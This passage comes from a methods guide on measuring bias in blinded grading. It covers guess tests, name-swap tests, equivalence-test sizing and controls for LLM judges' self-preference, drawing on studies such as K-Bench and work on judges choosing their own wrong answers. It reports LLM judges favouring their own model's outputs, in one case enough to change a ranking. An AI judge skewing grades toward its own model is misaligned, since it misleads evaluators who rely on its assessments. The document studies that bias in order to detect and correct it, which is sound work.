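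A stronger reply is to compare only packets of similar quality. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, the link between a model's strength and its accuracy weakened. Some models still beat chance, although there were too few samples for a firm conclusion. In the full data, when judges saw two texts side by side, the fitted accuracy against an equally rated model was above 50 percent for 21 of the 23 judges, and clearly so for 17. So quality explains much of the apparent recognition, but probably not all of it.

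Elo scores describe a model's average performance, so one of two equally rated models may still have written the better text on a given task. An evaluator with blind grades for every packet can match reports for quality more closely by comparing guesses only for Alder and Birch reports that other graders scored within a quarter of a point of each other.

### Cues that graders cannot name

A grader may also do badly on a guess test while a cue still affects her grades. This is plausible because, as noted earlier, judges seldom mention a label that has influenced them. Barkhordar and Thapa's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are a likely example. When shown one program at a time, Haiku claimed to have written at most 6 percent of any author's programs, including its own. Yet when it judged quality blind, it chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75 percent of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek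 chose Haiku's program in only 63 and 64 percent of the same pairs.

Much of Haiku's preference for its own work was a preference for documented code. When only one of the two programs had a docstring, Haiku chose that one 84 percent of the time. When two other models had written the programs, it still chose the one with the docstring 76 percent of the time. Haiku's preference for its own work disappeared after the researchers removed docstrings, comments and type labels and replaced the variable names.

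Whether the guess test would have given any warning depends on its format. When asked to choose its own program from a pair, Haiku was right 84 percent of the time against DeepSeek but only 32 percent against GPT-5, whose programs tend to be longer than Haiku's. The judges were mostly picking the longer, better documented program, so across 14 pairings of judge and opponent, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the judge's own program was the longer one.

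According to Ansari and colleagues, Alvarez-Arenas and others found that LLM judges can favour AI-written medical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on the length and wording of an answer than on whether the judge could tell who had written it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on a model's internal activity could detect the model's own text almost perfectly when the model also had the original prompt. A judge's internal activity can therefore contain information about the source that asking the judge to guess might never reveal.

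For this reason, evaluators should also train a classifier on the packets to estimate how much information about the source remains. With the 300 sales reports, they could train it on four fifths of the packets, test it on the rest, and repeat until every packet has been tested. Reports on the same task have to be in the same fifth, or the classifier can learn details of tasks that appear again in the test. Barkhordar and Thapa used a simple program that counts short strings of characters. On the cleaned code, it still picked the right author in 93 to 96 percent of pairs that included GPT-5, although no LLM judge did better than 58 percent on those pairs.

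If such a classifier does no better than chance, the evaluator has better grounds for confidence in the blinding than graders' failed guesses can give, though a more powerful classifier might still find something. A high score is harder to interpret. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, a program could name the model behind half of the selections, yet blinded judges showed no clear preference for their own. Sackett's objection also applies, because a classifier can learn that Birch's totals are usually right and Alder's are often wrong. This difference in accuracy helps identify the source, but the grader is also supposed to notice it.

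### Correct guesses and fair grades

Graders who guess correctly may still grade fairly. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rate answers to real mental health questions. Each participant read three questions, each with one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The invitation did not mention AI. Participants said how likely it was that an AI had written each answer only after they had rated all of them.

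Participants in both groups were right about both answers to a question between 45 and 60 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues put chance at 16 percent, since two of the five points on the scale counted as correct for each answer and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That may be too low, because anyone who suspected that each pair contained one answer of each kind could get both right half the time by guessing. Some participants assigned both answers to the same source, so not everyone reasoned this way, but the result is still weaker evidence of recognition than the comparison with 16 percent implies.

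Both groups generally rated the AI's answers higher. Among the public, those who could tell the answers apart did not rate them significantly differently from the rest. Most participants said they would rather seek help from a human therapist. If that preference had affected their ratings, the people who spotted the AI should have rated it lower, but there was no clear sign that they did. The sample of therapists was too small for the same analysis.

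This analysis measures whether participants guessed correctly, but a wrong guess can bias a grade as much as a right one. An evaluator should therefore compare the grades of reports that graders attributed to Alder with the grades of those they attributed to Birch, regardless of which system wrote them. If the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, the graders may have marked reports up because they thought Alder wrote them, or they may have attributed reports to Alder because the reports were good. Matching reports on quality narrows the possible explanations, but to separate cause from effect, the evaluator has to control what the graders believe by putting a name on each report herself.

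## Testing by changing what the grader is told

A guess test shows what graders know about the source of a report, but not how that knowledge affects their grades. To measure the effect, an evaluator can tell the grader something different about the same work, or remove one piece of information and have the same grader score the work again. When an LLM judge grades its own model's work alongside other work, the evaluator can also check whether the judge still favours that model after blinding.

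### The same report under two names

In a swap test, the grader scores the same work more than once, and only one statement about the work changes between gradings. The published experiments with model names, authorship labels and earlier scores used this design. Their results vary so much between graders and prompts that evaluators should run the test on their own graders.

For the spreadsheet case, she could start with blinded reports by Alder and Birch on many similar tasks. She makes two copies of each report, adds the line "Prepared by Alder" to one and "Prepared by Birch" to the other, and has an LLM judge score every copy in a fresh session. For each report she subtracts the grade under Birch's name from the grade under Alder's name. The estimated effect is the average of these differences over *n* reports:

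effect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

| Report | Grade as "Alder" | Grade as "Birch" | Difference *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by Alder | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 2, written by Birch | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, written by Alder | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| 4, written by Birch | 9 | 8 | +1 |

These four reports scored 0.25 higher on average under Alder's name. Each row compares two grades of the same report, so the report's quality cancels out.

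She has to blind the packets before she adds the names, because a file that still has "Birch" in its properties would contradict the label on the Alder copy. A third copy with no name would show whether Alder's name raises grades or Birch's name lowers them.

The attempt count and the cost need separate tests, because changing several lines at once would show only their combined effect. For the attempt count, one copy could read "first attempt" and the other "third attempt", with no earlier score or error message in either. For the cost, one copy could list $0.14 and the other $1.38, with the same model name on both so that the grader doesn't infer a different vendor from the price.

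People remember what they have read, so the same person should not grade both copies of a report. But some people grade more strictly than others, so using a different grader for each copy makes the results more variable, and the test needs more reports.

### When no significant effect is not enough

Suppose the evaluator tests 100 reports and finds an average difference of +0.15, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is 1.0 / √100 = 0.10, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.35. If Alder leads Birch by 0.3 points in the evaluation, the name could explain the whole lead, even though the interval includes zero and she might report that names have no significant effect. Small tests often find nothing significant because their intervals are so wide.

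Instead, she should decide before the test how large an effect she can tolerate, and call the name harmless only if the whole interval lies within that margin. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. If she plans to act on a lead of 0.3 points, she might tolerate a name effect of up to 0.1 points in either direction.

The number of reports depends on the standard deviation of the differences, *s*, and on how far the interval may extend on either side of the estimate, *h*:

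*n* = (1.96 × *s* / *h*)²

With *s* = 1.0 and *h* = 0.1, this gives about 384 pairs of grades.

| Standard deviation of differences | Interval of ±0.2 | Interval of ±0.1 | Interval of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 96 | 384 |
| 1.0 | 96 | 384 | 1,537 |
| 1.5 | 216 | 864 | 3,457 |

An interval of ±0.1 fits inside a margin of 0.1 only if the estimate is exactly zero, so 384 pairs are too few to show that an effect is below 0.1. She needs about 1,050 pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test when the name has no effect. Many equivalence tests use a 90 percent interval, which lowers the number to about 860. With 384 pairs and a 95 percent interval, she would need a margin of about 0.17 to have the same chance of passing.

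A very large test can detect effects too small to matter. With 10,000 pairs, an average of +0.05 would have an interval from 0.03 to 0.07. The effect is statistically significant, but it is well within her margin, so she can accept it.

She can estimate the standard deviation in a small pilot, which should include some reports that the judge scores twice unchanged, to show how much its grades vary on their own. If all the variation comes from this inconsistency, scoring each copy four times and averaging halves the standard deviation. She then needs 96 reports instead of 384, but still 768 grades in total. Repeated grading cannot replace a variety of reports. Popov's many gradings of the same four texts, for example, are weak evidence about other texts. They also showed that a name can help one text and hurt another, so she should look at the individual differences as well as the average.

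A swap test measures how much a fact would shift grades if the grader knew it, but not whether she can work it out from a blinded packet. For a rough estimate of the remaining bias, the evaluator can multiply the effect by the average Bang index, as in the guess-test example. If a printed name shifts grades by 0.4 points and the index is 0.10, the expected bias is 0.04 points. If the swap test had put the name's effect within 0.1 points of zero, the evaluator would have less reason to worry about the name leaking.

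Even then, a test that swaps names would miss the kind of self-preference that judges showed in the medical experiment when the names were hidden.

### Grading again with one layer removed

An evaluator can also take real packets, remove one layer of information, and have the same judge grade them again. If removing the names changes Alder's average from 7.4 to 7.0 and Birch's from 6.6 to 7.0, the names accounted for the entire 0.8 gap. If both averages fall by 0.3 instead, the names affected the grades but not the gap.

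Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, used this method to correct a problem in their own grading. They asked nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to describe short silent animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. Three LLM judges scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. The researchers then compared these scores with people's scores from earlier psychology studies.

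The judges did not know which model had written a description, but their prompt included the type of clip, what happens in it and what score to expect. For the clips about persuasion and deceit, the expected score was 4 to 5, based on an average of 4.3 for typical adults. Human raters in the original studies knew the type of clip and the story, but were not given an expected score. Including the expected score also made the comparison partly circular, since it could pull the judges' scores towards the human average that the researchers used as a benchmark.

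The researchers removed only the hint and gave the same three judges byte-identical descriptions and the same rubric. They did this for two versions of the experiment, in which the models saw 16 frames of each clip either with or without numbers. Each version had 324 combinations of model, clip and judge. The table shows the results for the clips about persuasion and deceit.

| Version | Average with hint | Average without hint | Median with hint | Median without hint |
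|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered frames | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unnumbered frames | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The hint had apparently raised the scores slightly, towards the human average. Removing it therefore strengthened the paper's finding that the models attribute less intention to the triangles than typical adults do. For every type of clip, the models' average results were still closest to those of the same human group.

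The comparison has no control in which the judges regraded the descriptions with the hint still there, so some of the change could be ordinary inconsistency. That share is probably small, because the judges ran at temperature zero, which minimises random variation, and in an earlier check they gave 14 sample descriptions the same scores five times in a row.

When the hint was removed, the averages fell but the medians stayed at 2.0. The same paper also used medians to check for same-family bias. Zhang and colleagues left out the 60 of 324 combinations in which the judge and the model came from the same family, found that the medians did not change, and concluded that there was no same-family bias at that level. However, a same-family bias similar in size to the effect of removing the hint could easily have left the medians unchanged too.

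The study illustrates the method but doesn't show how much names or retries affect grades, because the hint was not a fact about the executor. In the spreadsheet case, the evaluator could remove the names first, then the retry history and then the telemetry, to see which removal changes the grades.

A grade change after re-grading is harder to interpret than one in a swap test, because the missing information may have been useful. If the grade drops once Birch's remark about the rows with no discount is removed, the grader may have lost a reason to trust the totals. A swap test avoids this problem because both copies contain the same evidence.

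### Blinding audits that do not test blinding

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) used experts' preferences to guide an AI system that proposes new crystals. To test whether the guidance helped, one of the researchers compared diagrams of the crystals' electronic structure. Each pair contained one guided and one unguided crystal, and the researcher did not know which was which. Excluding ties, the researcher preferred the guided crystal in 65 percent of the comparisons.

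The researchers randomised which crystal appeared on the left, and nobody looked at the results until all the votes were in. Their "blinding audits" then found that the rater's choices did not drift with the order of presentation, that repeated comparisons always got the same answer, and that the rater did not favour either side of the screen.

A rater who recognised every guided crystal and always chose it would also pass all three checks. The audits help rule out carelessness and position bias, but they cannot show whether the rater was blind. A numerical score calculated by a program is better support for the result, because the program had no expectations about the guided system. The score favoured the guided crystal in 57 percent of the same comparisons.

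### What remains after blinding

When an LLM judge grades its own model's work, the evaluator can compare its grades with those of other judges. Brueckner and colleagues did this in K-Bench, where two of the three judges were also among the nine models under test. Their measure of residual self-preference is:

residual self-preference = (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)

Here *a* is the judge's average grade for its own model and *b* is its average for all the other models. The other judges' averages for the same work are *c* for the judge's model and *d* for the rest.

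Suppose Alder, as a judge, gives its own reports an average of 8 and the other reports an average of 6, while the other judges give these two groups averages of 7.5 and 6.5. Alder's residual self-preference is (8 − 6) − (7.5 − 6.5) = +1. If Alder scored every report one point lower, *a* and *b* would both fall by 1 and the result would be the same. If Alder's reports are better, the other judges should also score them higher, and subtracting *c* − *d* accounts for this.

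The K-Bench judges had the following averages:

| Average grade | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Grok 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, by this judge (*a*) | 7.90 | 7.26 |
| Other models, by this judge (*b*) | 5.06 | 6.11 |
| Own model, by the other judges (*c*) | 8.10 | 6.80 |
| Other models, by the other judges (*d*) | 6.09 | 5.76 |
| Residual self-preference | +0.83 | +0.11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol graded other models' runs about a full point lower than the other judges did, but its own runs only slightly lower. This self-preference is easy to overlook because it still graded itself more harshly than the other judges did.

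This was enough to affect the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 overall, but the other two judges put Claude Opus 5 first, with scores of 8.15 and 8.29. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 6.40.

The +0.83 may be too low. The weakest models scored so badly with every judge that GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to mark them down further, which makes it look less harsh on competing models than it was. It scored the four models from other vendors that the other judges rated above 6 an average of 1.53 points lower than those judges did. It scored itself only 0.21 points lower, a difference of 1.32, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same vendor, only 0.43 points lower.

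The judges could not see any names, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised its own style and that of its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna. It may also have applied different standards, and Brueckner and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two explanations. If it penalised overclaiming more heavily than the other judges did, it could have produced similar grades without recognising any model's work. The judges recorded overclaiming in 6 percent of their assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 percent of those of GPT-5.6 Luna, but in 28 to 68 percent for the four outside models that GPT-5.6 Sol marked down most. This evidence is partly circular, because GPT-5.6 Sol made a third of the assessments.

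### Better answers and hard questions

A strong model is often right to prefer its own answers, because they are better. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 2.84 points higher than those of the other models, and the other judges also scored them higher, by 2.01 points.

Studies such as Mahbub and Feng's allow for this by looking at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method still exaggerates self-preference. If the judge got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one no matter who wrote them.

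To allow for this, the researchers replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose Alder and a third model both get a question wrong, while Birch gets it right. When Alder has to choose between its own answer and Birch's, it gives its own a 40 percent probability of being the better one. When the third model's wrong answer takes the place of its own, Alder gives that one 36 percent. Only the remaining 4 percentage points can be a preference for its own work:

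excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

If several other models had also got the question wrong, the researchers averaged over their answers. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. In total they repeated four earlier studies with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. These are some of the results:

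| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Maths | 42.7% | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

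On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, but about half of the results were still statistically significant. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. It persisted especially on the general knowledge questions, where 7 of the 11 judges still showed a significant excess.

The control also changed which judges looked most biased. On programming problems, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong program 25.8 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the 11 judges, but its excess over the control was the highest, at 10.3 points.

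Roytburg and colleagues found further support in the judges' uncertainty, which they measured with entropy. Entropy is highest when a judge splits its probability evenly between two answers and zero when it is sure of one. A judge's average uncertainty about its own wrong answers had a correlation of 0.85 with its uncertainty about other models' wrong answers. This is what one would expect if the difficulty of the questions mattered more than who had answered them.

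One objection is that Alder could have good reason to prefer its own wrong answer if its mistake is subtle and the third model's is obvious. The researchers repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and again using only models of similar ability. Both gave consistent but less precise results. For summaries and other tasks without a correct answer, they relied on other language models to decide which answer was worse, and those models may have their own biases.

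Most of the judges are also several generations old, so the study does not show that 90 percent of the self-preference in newer models would also disappear. Neither K-Bench nor the medical experiment behind Answer Rank Bias included this control, so some of the self-preference they found could come from judges' difficulty with hard questions.

### Why uncertain judges still favour themselves

Even if a judge has no preference for its own answers, uncertainty can tilt a comparison in its favour. Its grading mistakes are concentrated on the questions it answered wrongly, where a mistake benefits its own model.

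Suppose Alder judges its own answers against Birch's on 60 questions that only one of them answered correctly, 30 each. Alder chooses the right answer on 90 percent of the questions it got right, but on only 60 percent of those it got wrong. It therefore awards itself 27 + 12 = 39 wins and gives Birch 21, when each should have 30. If Alder would choose any other model's wrong answers just as often as its own, its excess is zero.

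Roytburg and colleagues are right that such votes are not evidence of narcissism, but the comparison of Alder with Birch is just as unfair. Better blinding would not help, because Alder would make the same mistakes without knowing who wrote the answers. The evaluator needs a judge that can answer the questions, or at least one that does not share either system's mistakes.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before it decides does not reliably reduce self-preference. An earlier study found a reduction, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were inconsistent, and the Qwen models' self-preference seemed to increase.

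### Separating leakage from shared taste

If a judge still prefers its own model's output after these checks, the cause may be leakage, where something in the packet reveals the source and the judge's belief about the source changes the grade. It may also be shared taste, where the judge would favor the same features in any system's output.

An evaluator can test for leakage by putting the same name on every packet. Suppose Alder's residual self-preference is +0.6 on blinded packets and +0.5 when every report, including its own, says "Prepared by Birch". If Alder accepts the label, it has no reason to treat the reports differently based on their source, so about 0.1 of the original preference would come from leakage and 0.5 from something in the reports themselves. If Alder doubts the label, the test underestimates the leakage.

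To test whether the judge favors a style, she can look at how it grades the same features in other models' work. Barkhordar and Thapa did this when they checked whether Claude Haiku 4.5 also preferred documented code by other models. In the spreadsheet case, a neutral model could rewrite Birch's reports in Alder's style. If Alder grades the rewritten reports higher than the originals and other judges do not, Alder probably favors the style. Alder might also mistake the rewritten reports for its own, so she should label them all as Birch's.

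Neither test shows whether the preference is justified. Reports in Alder's own style may be easier to use, and the analyst can judge that better than another LLM judge can. For factual criteria, the evaluator can compare the grades with the correct answers.

The table compares the tests, including the guess test from the previous section.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
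| Guess test | Whether graders identify the source more often than chance, and in which packets | Whether the source affects their grades, or whether they are just attributing good work to the better system |
| Swap test | How much a stated name, attempt count or cost changes the grade of identical work | Whether graders can infer that fact from a blinded packet, or whether a judge likes its own model's style |
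| Re-grading with information removed | How much the grades, and the gaps between systems, depend on information in real packets | Whether the change is bias or the loss of useful evidence, or whether other cues remain |
| Residual self-preference | Whether a judge favours its own model more than other judges do | Whether the cause is leakage, taste or better judgment, or whether all the judges share a bias |
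| Comparison of equally wrong answers | Whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers to those of other models | Whether its other mistakes still make the comparison unfair |
| Checks of order, repeats and sides | Whether a grader is consistent and free of position bias | Whether the grader is blind |
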